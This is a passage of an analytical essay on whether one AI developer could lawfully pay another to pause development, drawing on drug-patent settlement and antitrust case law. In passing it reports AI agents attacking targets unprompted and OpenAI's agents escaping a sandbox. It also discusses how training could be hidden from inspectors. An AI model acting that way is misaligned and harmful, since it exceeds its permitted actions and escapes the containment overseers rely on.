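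A federal law would avoid the problem of state borders. The Preserve Access to Affordable Generics and Biosimilars Act, which Senators Amy Klobuchar and Chuck Grassley have sponsored in several Congresses, would create a similar presumption for the FTC to enforce. Companies would need "clear and convincing" evidence to rebut it, a higher standard than California's. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the latest version in April 2025. It also approved the 2021 and 2023 versions, but neither became law.

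### One settlement under each set of rules

In the ten-year example, with even odds in court and legal costs of $10 million for each side, the generic company might agree to wait until year 7. The brand company pays it $70 million to promote another drug, although the work is worth only $20 million. Subtracting the value of the work and the brand company's legal costs leaves $40 million of the payment unexplained.

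| Who brings the case | What they must prove | What the companies can answer | Is proof of actual delay needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, rule of reason | Market power and a large, unjustified payment that removed a risk of competition | The work was worth the money, or the deal had benefits that no less harmful deal could achieve | No |
| American buyers seeking damages | The same, plus earlier entry without the payment and an overcharge | The same, or that no generic would have come sooner | Yes |
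| European Commission, restriction by object | A real chance of entry, and a net gain that only a shared interest in not competing explains | The work was worth the money, or the deal qualifies for an exemption | No |
| California | The generic received something of value and agreed to hold back its product | The work was worth the money, or the benefits outweigh the harm | No |

On these facts, all four cases look strong at first, though the buyers could still fail to prove when the generic would have arrived. The results differ more if nobody can establish what the promotion was worth. The companies would lose in California, because they have to prove its value. The Commission should lose in Europe if a fair price remains a plausible explanation. The result in an American federal case could depend on who has to prove the justification, which Breyer left unclear.

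### The case for and against presumptions

Supporters of presumptions, such as the American Antitrust Institute, which filed a brief defending AB 824, can point to how much plaintiffs must prove under the rule of reason. The FTC spent ten years on the AndroGel case without getting a verdict on the payments. A presumption leaves fewer issues to try and puts the burden on the companies that negotiated the side deal and hold the files on it.

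European cases have still been slow. Lundbeck's deals dated from 2002 and the last appeals ended in 2021, while Teva and Cephalon's case took twenty years from settlement to final judgment. Part of the delay came from the Commission's late start rather than the legal test. According to Covington, the Danish authority told the Commission about Lundbeck's agreements in 2003, but the Commission did not open proceedings against Alpharma until 2010.

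Predictability is probably the better argument. Under AB 824, a company knows it can settle by agreeing on an entry date and modest legal costs, and that it should be ready to justify any other terms. Companies seem to respond to clear limits, since the explicit payments that remained in 2021 all stayed within the FTC's $7 million cap.

The main drawback of a presumption is that it may block harmless or even helpful settlements. The risk-averse brand that Harris and colleagues describe, which pays the generic and still lets it in early, would have to prove its unusual circumstances or settle without paying. Most companies can settle without paying, so the loss is likely to be small for cash payments. It could be larger for genuine business deals. A brand and a generic that would both gain from a $2 million supply contract may drop it, or put it off until well after the settlement, if a court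 could later doubt the price and impose a $20 million penalty.

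## What one AI developer would buy by paying another to pause

An AI developer that paid a competitor to pause work would have no patent dispute to settle, so it would be paying to gain customers, to reduce the danger to everyone, or both.

There is no publicly known case of one AI developer paying another to stop or slow development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Associated Press, 2026) describes a lawsuit accusing the four companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, but the suit alleges coordination rather than payment. Unpaid pauses are hard to find too. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with threats to human survival, published a letter asking all developers to stop training runs for six months. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed the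 letter and no developer paused.

OpenAI's charter contains the nearest thing to a standing offer to pause. If a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting this project." Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that the charter doesn't define such a project or what counts as close. The company that stops would also be helping the company that continues, which is the reverse of a paid pause.

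### Who pays, and who keeps working

A leading developer could keep working and pay a rival to stop. Both could slow down, with a payment to whichever loses more. Or an outside body, such as a government or a charitable fund, could pay developers to slow down. All three would be paid pauses in the everyday sense, but the payers would have different aims.

In an invented example, a leader expects to earn 70 over some period if its rival competes and 100 if the rival pauses. The rival expects to earn 20 if it competes and 5 from sales of its existing models if it pauses.

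If the rival pauses and the leader doesn't, the leader gains 30 and the rival loses 15, so any payment between 15 and 30 leaves both better off. At a payment of 20, the leader ends up with 80 and the rival with 25. Together they earn 105 instead of 90, which gives them the same reason to make a deal as a brand and a generic have, though no patent is involved. Some of the extra 15 might be research spending the rival saves, but much of it would probably come from customers who pay more or have less choice.

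None of these figures depends on how dangerous AI is. The leader would offer the same amount of money whether the pause made an accident less likely, had no effect on the risk, or made an accident more likely because the rival was more careful than the leader.

In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), such a deal does nothing directly for safety. Two companies each choose how fast to develop, from not at all to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady, slower pace. Once the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, a disaster could end both companies' profits. The risk depends only on how far ahead that company is. Suppose the leader is at 10, the rival at 7 and safety at 8, so the gap that matters is 2. If the leader pays the rival to stay at 7 and advances to 11 while safety reaches 8.5, the gap becomes 2.5, the same as without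 the deal. The leader would still profit, because in the model each company earns more when the other's technology is weaker.

In practice, companies behind the leader are probably dangerous too. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets without being asked to. (Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, and admits that Anthropic has had similar but milder incidents.) Paying an accident-prone rival to stop could prevent a worse incident. A leader with nobody close behind it might also take more care, but the deal doesn't require this, and the leader gains the same 30 in sales whether or not it does.

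### A third developer

The leader gains 30 only if nobody takes the rival's place. If a third developer stays active and wins most of the customers the rival gives up, the pause might be worth only 10 to the leader. The rival still wants at least 15, so they make no deal. If the third developer also wants 15, paying both to pause would use up the leader's whole gain of 30.

For American companies, the rivals most likely to keep working during a pause are in China. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026) reports that Amodei called the chances of China joining a global pause "very low" but said it was worth trying. Betz's *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (2026) reports that he would support a pause only if it were also verifiable. Amodei was talking about safety and national advantage, not sales, but a developer that paid a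 rival to pause would face the same problem, because Chinese developers could continue.

The rival may also want far more than its lost sales. A generic drug maker that waits can usually launch the same pill later, while an AI developer's technology may be out of date by the time it resumes work. Investors would also notice a pause. Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading toward very large share offerings when the heads of several developers called for a slowdown in September 2026, though OpenAI said it would not go public that year. If the pause cost the rival another 40 in later profits, its minimum price would rise from 15 to 55. The leader would pay that only if it expected to gain at least as much from the rival's lasting weakness.

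### When the payer slows down too

If the leader also has to slow down, it gives up most of the new products it would have sold and gains only 5. The rival still loses 15. Together they earn 80 instead of 90, so no payment can leave both better off on sales alone.

| Arrangement | Leader's gain in sales profit | Rival's loss | Payments that suit both on sales profit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival pauses, leader continues | 30 | 15 | 15 to 30 |
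| The same, with a third developer active | 10 | 15 | None |
| Leader and rival both slow down | 5 | 15 | None |

If the leader pays 15 anyway, it spends 10 more than it gets back from sales, and something else has to explain the 10.

Fear of a disaster could lead the leading developer to want a slowdown. If its later profits are worth 1,000 to it, and the slowdown cuts the chance of losing them all by one percentage point, the slowdown is worth another 10. But the leader might also want to head off a strict new law, please investors, or preserve a lead that it thinks is worth more than the sales forecast suggests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed slowing it. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This doesn't show bad faith,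 since few leaders would agree to a slowdown on any other terms, but it does make a leader's support weak evidence of how much danger the slowdown would remove.

Even a leader that pays a rival to pause purely out of fear of a disaster counts only its own losses. If the disaster would cost everyone else 100,000, cutting its chance by one percentage point is worth 1,000 to them, but the leader counts only the 10 that the cut is worth to itself. The amount a developer will pay therefore measures its private gain, including its own safety, and is a poor measure of how much safer everyone else becomes.

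Developers may not need to be paid to pause if they think the risk of disaster is high enough. Fudenberg and Koh find that two companies that care only about profit will not both keep racing when the risk is high, but will race when it is low. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last, depending on what each company expects the other to do. A payment would then help mainly if it made a promise to slow down more believable.

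It also isn't obvious which company should be paid. If both stop where they are, the follower loses its chance to catch up, so it has the better claim to the money. In the restrained strategy that Fudenberg and Koh study, the leader waits while the follower keeps racing until it catches up. The leader gives up its advantage, so one might expect the follower to pay.

Companies could also arrange in advance to reduce the losses. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends an existing model of an AI race by letting developers choose whether to join a windfall clause, a promise to share very large future profits. If the other developers were among those who shared the profits, they would lose less by coming second or slowing down, though the clause doesn't make anyone pause.

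### When an outside body pays

A government or a charitable fund has no AI sales to protect, so it could base its payments on the danger to everyone. But if it paid the rival 15 to stop and let the leader continue, the leader would collect its extra 30 without paying anything. Getting both to slow down would cost the outside body as little as 10, if the leader put its own gain of 5 toward the rival's loss of 15. If the leader were the fund's main donor, it would in effect be paying its rival.

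An outside payer, like a brand-name drug company that pays off challengers, could attract more companies that want to be paid. They might rush to reach the frontier to qualify, or announce a huge training run they never meant to start. The payer could limit this by paying only developers that were already at the frontier when it announced the scheme, but newcomers would then have no reason to stop.

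### What the drug deals have that an AI deal would lack

The first filer's exclusivity lets a brand hold back many generics by paying one, but no law makes AI developers wait behind a company that has paused. The nearest thing to a bottleneck in AI is the supply of advanced chips. Felstead cites descriptions of the manufacturer TSMC as having a "near monopoly" on making them, and of ASML as having a similar hold over the machines that TSMC and others need. But paying a rival developer to pause doesn't restrict anyone else's access to chips, and may even free some of the rival's chips and engineers for a competitor.

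Drug deals also have a natural end, because the patent expires. The companies therefore know the longest delay they could agree on and can put a price on each year. The danger from AI has no fixed end date. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the time a pause takes to restore safety equals the gap between AI and safety divided by the speed of safety progress. If the gap equals six months of full-speed AI development, the pause has to last a year when safety advances half as fast as that, and two years when it advances a quarter as fast. Existing models remain a source of risk during the pause.

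In practice nobody can measure either number well. The two developers would have to choose between ending the pause on a fixed date, which might come too early, and ending it when a safety condition is met, which might never happen. A rival that agreed to the condition would not know how much income it was giving up, so it would find it hard to set a price.

Enforcement would also be harder. A generic company that launched early would face a suit for breaking the settlement and probably another for infringing the patent. An AI developer that paid a rival to pause would have only the contract, which a court might refuse to enforce if the deal broke antitrust law. The developer could pay in installments, as Solvay did with Actavis, and stop if the rival cheated. But suppose undetected work is worth 40 to the rival, and getting caught means losing both that 40 and a payment of 20. Cheating is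 then worthwhile unless the chance of getting caught is above two thirds.

Detecting a violation may not be enough to enforce a pause when governments are involved. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that governments that comply could not force a powerful government to comply if it refused.

### Checking that a developer has stopped

Anyone can see whether a generic pill is on sale. Its maker needs FDA approval, pharmacies have to stock it, and the brand-name manufacturer sees its sales fall. An AI developer's new products are visible too, but the work a pause is meant to stop happens months earlier, inside the company.

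Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from the company's research institute, warns that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Their chips and electricity have many other uses, so a busy data center could be serving customers or training a new model. A developer that secretly continues while the others wait may take the lead, so every participant has a strong reason to cheat. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their newest capabilities until release, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

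Some research is so small that an inspector looking only for giant training runs would miss it. The same essay describes an experiment in which AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. Humans chose the problem and designed the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Besides being hard to detect, such research would be hard to ban, because a pause is meant to allow more safety research, and much of what developers learn from that research could help them build stronger models.

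Even a cooperative developer is difficult to assess. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR needed an invitation, about 11 weeks of company data and interviews with employees to make that estimate (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). A developer that had been paid to pause would have a strong incentive to cooperate less.

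Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators ongoing access much like that of employees, and Anthropic has started doing so. This is probably the most practical way to check a pause among willing companies, though it would not help with a developer that refused to let evaluators in. It would work best if the contract let them see all of the company's computing and talk to staff privately.

### What a serious agreement would have to specify

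Anthropic's essay sets requirements for a meaningful pause. Several well-funded developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. If a leading developer paid its rival to stop but kept working itself, the arrangement would not meet the first requirement.

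The company expected to slow down or pause if other frontier developers verifiably did the same, and it did not ask for payment. Its position has since become less clear. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", a few weeks before saying he would support a verified global pause that included China. The statements are compatible if he thinks the conditions will almost certainly not be met, but a rival could not plan around such an offer.

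The essay also leaves open what should trigger a pause, what should end it and who should adjudicate. A commentary from the National University of Singapore objects that a pause without exit criteria is only a deferral. The trigger is also unsettled. AFP's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026) reports that by December 2026 the two companies had begun publishing measures of how fast their models were advancing, but disagreed about both the unit and the point at which to slow down.

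Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, had proposed more definite terms in 2023. As Felstead describes their scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and fine-tuning it, developing and releasing similar models, and publishing related research. The other developers are told and do the same with their own similar models. Researchers then study the dangerous capability and add safeguards, and work resumes only when the models meet set safety thresholds.

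The scheme has four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or sign a contract requiring each other to pause. They could all hire the same auditor, who would test their models and tell everyone when to stop. Or a law could require the pause. Payment fits most easily into the contract or the shared audit. If the law required the pause, any compensation would presumably come from the state.

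*Response to "Coordinated pausing"*, a blog post on the scheme, raises the concern that developers will fear falling behind and will need a clear reason to accept the losses from pausing. Compensation could provide that reason, but it would also change developers' incentives around the tests. In the worked example, a rival that loses 15 from a pause and receives 20 for it would want a model to fail, even its own, while a developer that expects to pay would want every model to pass. Compensation should therefore cover no more than the actual loss, and a developer whose own model fails should perhaps get nothing, though that would give it a reason to test less thoroughly.

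Under a paid pause, a tester's finding could move billions of dollars between the companies it was testing, so the tester's independence is especially important. Neither the payer nor the recipient should be able to choose the tester or end its contract. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although developers have given it computing credits and free access to their models.

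## How antitrust law would classify a paid pause

A pause with clear triggers and an honest auditor could still be illegal. The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to drug settlements in a case where the brand-name manufacturer held a patent that might have entitled it to keep the generic off the market. An AI developer normally has no right to stop a rival from training models, so paying the rival to stop looks more like the agreements to divide a market or limit output that courts condemn per se.

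### Palmer without a patent

The nearest precedent is the bar-exam case, *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia, Inc.* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1990). BRG and Harcourt Brace Jovanovich (HBJ), the country's largest provider of bar-exam courses, competed hard in Georgia from 1977 to 1979. In 1980 HBJ agreed to leave Georgia, and BRG agreed not to compete with HBJ anywhere else. BRG also got an exclusive license to use HBJ's materials and its Bar/Bri brand in Georgia. In return, BRG paid HBJ $100 per student and 40% of revenue above $350.

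BRG, which kept the state's market, paid HBJ, which left it, much as a leading AI developer might pay a rival to pause. If the 40% applied to each student's fee, HBJ received $120 of a $400 price. BRG kept the other $280, nearly twice the $150 it used to charge.

Two lower courts had found this lawful, partly because the companies had not agreed on a price or split up a market where both were selling. The Supreme Court reversed them without hearing argument. It held that competitors may not divide markets, whether they split a single market or each take a whole one. The agreement was illegal even though it included a license that gave BRG real course materials in return for what it paid.

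Breyer's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court in *FTC v. Actavis, Inc.* (2013) cites *Palmer* on its first page as a case that struck down an agreement not to compete. He introduces it with "cf.", which lawyers use for a case that is comparable but does not settle the point. He cites it again beside the Eleventh Circuit's remark that antitrust law typically forbids a company to pay a potential competitor to stay out of a market. The Eleventh Circuit called reverse payments "atypical" because one of the companies owns a patent, and it concluded that the patent made the deal immune. Breyer rejected that conclusion but did not question the general rule against paying potential competitors to stay out.

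Actavis does not strictly hold that such a payment is illegal per se without a patent, because Justice Breyer had no reason to decide that question, but that is still the natural reading. Judge Anderson, who was far friendlier to the drug companies, had written in Valley Drug that he would readily have condemned Abbott's payments if Abbott had owned no patent. Breyer also told courts to compare a payment with the cost of the lawsuit the companies avoided, and a normal paid pause avoids no lawsuit.

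In Palmer, HBJ and BRG each gave up territory, while a paid pause might restrict only one developer. HBJ also left Georgia completely, while a developer that paused could keep selling its existing models. But Felstead notes that competitors can divide a market by product category as well as by geography. A developer that kept selling older, cheaper models but stopped training new ones would leave the most advanced products to the payer. A court that did not see this as market division could call it an output restriction, which Felstead defines broadly enough to include limits on developing a product.

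### Agreements to hold back technology

In two cases about cars, antitrust authorities rejected reasoning similar to a defense that a developer might offer for a pause. The developer might argue that the pause covers research and that customers can still buy everything already on sale.

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that since 1953 they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing pollution controls for cars. The companies shared their patents on the equipment without royalties, which left each of them little reason to invent something better. The government also alleged that they had agreed not to install certain devices before set dates. They had told California that exhaust controls could not be ready before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices from outside suppliers,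 the carmakers had them ready for the 1966 models.

The case ended that October in a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a trial. The companies admitted nothing, but the decree barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and required them to license their existing patents on such equipment for free. Because no judge ruled on the conduct, the case is weak authority for the per se rule, but it shows that the government thought Section 1 of the Sherman Act covered an agreement about research, even research into equipment that few car buyers were asking for.

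The European Commission went further in July 2021. Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides from their exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue, and a car with a larger tank can use more of it. From 2009 to 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group discussed tank sizes and AdBlue consumption at technical meetings. The Commission found that they had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do it. It treated this as a restriction by object and fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel.

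All three admitted the infringement. It was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on limits to technical development, with no price fixing or market sharing, and the Commission reduced the fines by a fifth because this kind of case was new. Companies in a second case would be unlikely to get that reduction. Article 101 also lists limiting "technical development" among its examples of forbidden agreements, so arguing that it restricted only research would help a developer very little in Europe.

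The Commission also told the carmakers that they could standardize the AdBlue filler neck, discuss quality standards for the fluid and develop dosing software together, but could not promise to avoid outdoing one another. Writing shared safety tests for AI resembles the joint work the Commission accepted, while an agreement between AI developers on a maximum pace resembles the promise it prohibited.

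In both car cases, the companies held back equipment that would have made their products cleaner, while an AI pause would hold back the technology people fear. This difference is important for judging whether the agreement is good for the world, but it matters less when a court classifies the agreement by the kind of competition the companies gave up.

### Reasons a court might hesitate

Courts sometimes refuse to apply the per se rule to agreements that seem to fit it. Felstead, citing the college football case NCAA v. Board of Regents, says this can happen when judges have little experience with the type of arrangement, or when the industry could not offer its product at all without some restraints among competitors.

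In NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984), the Court relied only on the fact that college football requires some restraints among competitors to exist, and said that inexperience with the arrangement was not its reason. Broadcast Music v. CBS (1979) better supports the hesitation about new arrangements. The Court used the rule of reason there for a license that covered songs by thousands of composers at a single price. Nobody could have sold that license without the composers' cooperation, whereas AI models exist without an agreement to pause.

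Inexperience with an industry is also a poor defense. In Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society (1982), doctors who had agreed on maximum fees argued that courts knew too little about health care to condemn the agreements per se. The Supreme Court answered that it did not have to justify the rule again for each industry. A court could say the same about AI, since courts have seen companies pay competitors to stay out of a market, even if they have never seen a contract to stop training when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

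A time limit does not help much, since the Sixth Circuit condemned the Cardizem agreement per se even though it was due to end with the patent suit. It might help more if the pause started only when a model failed a published test and ended when researchers had fixed the problem. Companies that wanted to raise prices would be unlikely to choose that trigger, because they could not predict when it would take effect. Felstead thinks that an independent auditor and objective tests, which leave the companies no discretion, would give them at least a colorable argument for the rule of reason.

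Some antitrust specialists expect courts to be able to apply existing law to safety agreements between AI developers. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), unnamed experts considered how the law should treat agreements between competing AI companies to slow or coordinate new capabilities for safety. One wrote that general rule-of-reason analysis could handle legitimate cooperation, and another suggested using a standard-setting organization under existing law. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room for joint safety work than they seem to think. But neither source is about one company paying another, and a payment makes it harder to describe a pause as ordinary safety work.

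### When the pause is part of a joint project

The most promising route to the rule of reason is the doctrine of ancillary restraints. Competitors who work together on something productive can usually agree to limits on competition that are reasonably necessary for the project, and a court judges those limits under the rule of reason. If limiting competition is the agreement's only purpose, the court calls the limits naked restraints and applies the per se rule.

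Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises (1985) is a standard example. An appliance store and a building-supplies store agreed to share a new building, and each promised not to sell the other's main products there. Judge Easterbrook treated the promises as ancillary because neither store would have wanted to help draw customers to the building if the other could then take its sales. Together the stores offered shoppers something new, and he wrote that the rule of reason is the norm when cooperation adds to productivity "through integration of efforts".

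AI developers already have projects of this kind. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives more than 40 companies, including Google and Microsoft, access to an unreleased model that they may use only to find and fix security flaws. That limit is probably ancillary, because Anthropic would be reluctant to share the model if Google could use it to improve its own products. A promise by Google to stop training its own models would be different, because fixing security flaws doesn't require it. Singh argues that even the existing project could break Section 1, because members share technical information privately and outsiders have to wait for the same protection.

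A pause could fit the doctrine if it were secondary to a joint research project. Suppose two developers find the same dangerous capability in their models. They pool staff and computing for six months to learn how to control it, and agree not to release models that have it until the work is done. If one supplies most of the computing, the other might pay it a share of the cost. A court could see why the project requires the delay and what the payment covers. It would have more trouble seeing why the project requires either company to stop unrelated work, or why a company that contributes only its agreement to pause should be paid.

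The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also puts joint research ventures under the rule of reason. The Act would not cover most pauses, because it excludes agreements that restrict a member's research outside the venture, unless the restriction is reasonably needed to protect confidential information.

### How the design changes the risk

Alaga and Schuett proposed a pausing scheme with four versions, and Felstead finds that the antitrust risk depends on how firmly each version commits the developers. None of the four requires a payment, so the last column extends the analysis to paid pauses.

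| Version | What commits the developers | Felstead's assessment | Effect of adding a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Public pressure only | Little risk, because there is no agreement | A competitor's payment for pausing creates an agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | Considerable risk of per se treatment | The payer appears to have bought the pause |
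| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with the same auditor | More defensible, but may work like a joint limit on output | The auditor could become a channel for money between competitors |
| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | No antitrust violation | Compensation from the state adds no agreement, but a side payment between developers might |

Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work also help a plaintiff. Firm commitments, duties to notify the other parties, inspections and penalties for cheating all show that an agreement exists and what its terms are. A vague understanding would be harder to prove in court but much less useful for safety.

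In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safer project and to assist it, with the details to be worked out in individual agreements. Simply stopping would be a unilateral act. But the other company would presumably have to consent to the assistance, and Felstead concludes that the arrangement might then count as an agreement to restrict output. Such a deal would be hard to explain as a sharing of monopoly profit, though, unless OpenAI got something in return for its help.

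### Buist v. Anthropic

A federal court in California may soon have to classify an unpaid slowdown. On September 18, 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in Buist v. Anthropic PBC. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini and want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They allege that the four companies violated Section 1 by agreeing to improve their competing products more slowly, and they seek treble damages and an injunction.

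The plaintiffs' evidence is mostly public. On September 12, Amodei published his essay calling for developers to cooperate on slowing down. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all responded favorably the same day. The plaintiffs treat the essay as an offer and the responses as acceptance, describing the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the plaintiffs cite no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement* (Eastman, 2026) reports that they also say the coordination began to take shape months before the essay.

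Much of the complaint concerns what the companies said about antitrust law. Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later, by Stan's account, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun several weeks earlier. The plaintiffs argue that the companies asked about a waiver because they knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one proves intent.

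The point about the waiver is weak. Companies ask for legal protection when the law is unclear, and they would ask less often if courts treated such requests as admissions of guilt. AI companies have since asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and the plaintiffs say they don't object to such requests. Lehane's statement is probably more useful to the plaintiffs because it points to private discussions. If the case reaches discovery, they can ask what the companies told each other.

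The plaintiffs claim that a slower pace of development makes a paid subscription worth less. Antitrust law recognizes lower quality as a harm, but this one would be hard to measure. Suppose a subscriber pays $240 a year and the slowdown makes the service 5% less valuable. The loss is $12, which comes to $120 million a year for ten million subscribers, or $360 million after trebling. An expert would have to justify the 5% by estimating which models the companies would have released without the agreement, and when. The Nexium buyers lost over a similar question, even though their case involved a single, known drug.

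The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies' safety fears are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, told reporters that AI could "quickly spin out of human control" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies control its safety. The plaintiffs accept much of the reason for slowing down but object to who decides, which is unusual for antitrust plaintiffs.

The companies will probably argue first that they never agreed to anything. Under Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), plaintiffs must plead facts that suggest an agreement, and similar behavior is not enough if each company might have chosen it alone. The companies can say that the four executives endorsed an idea without promising to act on it. Amodei soon called stopping or pausing development infeasible and undesirable, and by December Anthropic and OpenAI still could not agree on how to measure their pace. The plaintiffs can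 answer that an illegal agreement does not need exact terms or a signature, and that the executives were replying directly to one another.

Even if the companies agreed to something, they could call it an agreement to discuss safety, which a court would more likely judge under the rule of reason. They could also deny that anyone was injured, because the consumers sued six days after the essay, before a slowdown could have affected many products. That argument is stronger against the claim for damages than against the request for an injunction, which requires only a threatened loss.

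The court does not appear to have ruled on the complaint yet. The companies cannot count on much sympathy from enforcers. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of AI companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together.

### What a payment would add

A payment would remove most of the doubt about whether the companies had agreed, because a developer doesn't pay a competitor for a decision the competitor has already made on its own. Companies do slow down independently. According to a Fortune headline, OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was pausing training for a second time after its AI agents escaped a sandbox, a closed environment for running them safely. The plaintiffs in Buist have to infer an agreement from an essay and some replies, but they could ask for the contract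 if one of the companies had paid another.

If the court used the rule of reason, it would examine the size of the payment as in Actavis. The companies could subtract from the payment the fair value of anything else the payer received, such as safety research or access to the rival's test results, but not saved litigation costs, because there was no litigation.

The formula from the drug cases becomes simpler too. Without a lawsuit, the payer can't win a court order or save on legal bills, so the shortest pause it will accept is the payment divided by its yearly gain from the rival's absence. If the period in the earlier AI example is one year, the leader gains 30 a year in sales profit while the rival stops and the leader continues. If sales are its only motive, it will pay 20 only for a pause of at least eight months. The leader has bought all eight months of that delay, whereas in a drug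 settlement some of the wait may reflect the strength of the patent.

If both companies slow down, the leader gains only 5 a year, so it would take three years to recover a payment of 15 from sales. A larger payment therefore makes it less plausible that the leader is simply buying market share, whereas in the drug cases it makes it more plausible that the payer is buying delay.

A court should be cautious about giving the companies credit for this. The 5 would come from the leader's own forecast, which the leader would have a strong incentive to keep low. The leader might also expect the pause to weaken its rival permanently, which could be worth far more than a year of sales. Documents written before the negotiations would be better evidence than a forecast prepared for trial.

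This arithmetic doesn't matter under the per se rule, because a court that saw the payment as compensation for leaving a market would not ask whether the amount was reasonable.

### Three kinds of paid pause

If a leader pays a rival to stop but keeps working itself, the agreement is close to the one in Palmer, because one company leaves and the one that stays shares its gains. The leader would struggle to call the pause ancillary, because the two companies are not producing anything together. It would also struggle to explain why the danger requires only its rival to stop. This version of a paid pause is the most likely to be illegal per se. Criminal charges are possible, but a civil suit is probably more likely because the deal would be novel.

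The leader would also risk a claim under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which forbids monopolization. A plaintiff has to show that a company has monopoly power and gained or kept it by excluding rivals rather than by offering a better product. The plaintiffs in Palmer made such a claim, but the Supreme Court did not rule on it.

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta held that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, largely through contracts that made it the default search engine. One of those contracts was with Apple, which Google paid about $20 billion in 2022. Mehta found that these payments also reduced Apple's incentive to build its own search engine. If a leading AI developer openly paid a rival to stop developing AI, it would be easier for a plaintiff to show that the payment discouraged the rival from competing.

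Monopoly power would be harder to show while several developers compete at the frontier. Suppose the leader has 45% of the market, the rival that pauses has 30%, and other companies have 25%. If all the rival's customers switch to the remaining companies in proportion to their market shares, the leader ends up with about 64%. Judge Learned Hand thought it doubtful in 1945 that 60% or 64% was enough for a monopoly, and courts still tend to look for more. But a plaintiff can also allege attempted monopolization, which requires a dangerous probability of success and an intent to monopolize. Paying the second-largest competitor to pause is good evidence of intent.

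When both companies slow down, monopolization is a smaller worry, because the leader gives up most of its chance to pull ahead. The agreement still restricts output on its face, and in one respect it is worse for customers than the one-sided deal, because they lose improvements from both companies. A court that looked only for lost competition might therefore be harder on the agreement that could do the most for safety. The companies would have the best chance of defending it if they tied the slowdown to joint research, limited it to work that failed an independent test, and kept the payment within the recipient's documented costs.

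An outside payer changes the analysis only if each developer really deals with it separately. A charitable fund that offered one developer a grant to slow down would not create an agreement between competitors. But a developer may want to know that the others will stop too. If the fund promises each developer that the money and the pause depend on everyone accepting, a court could find that the developers agreed with one another through the fund.

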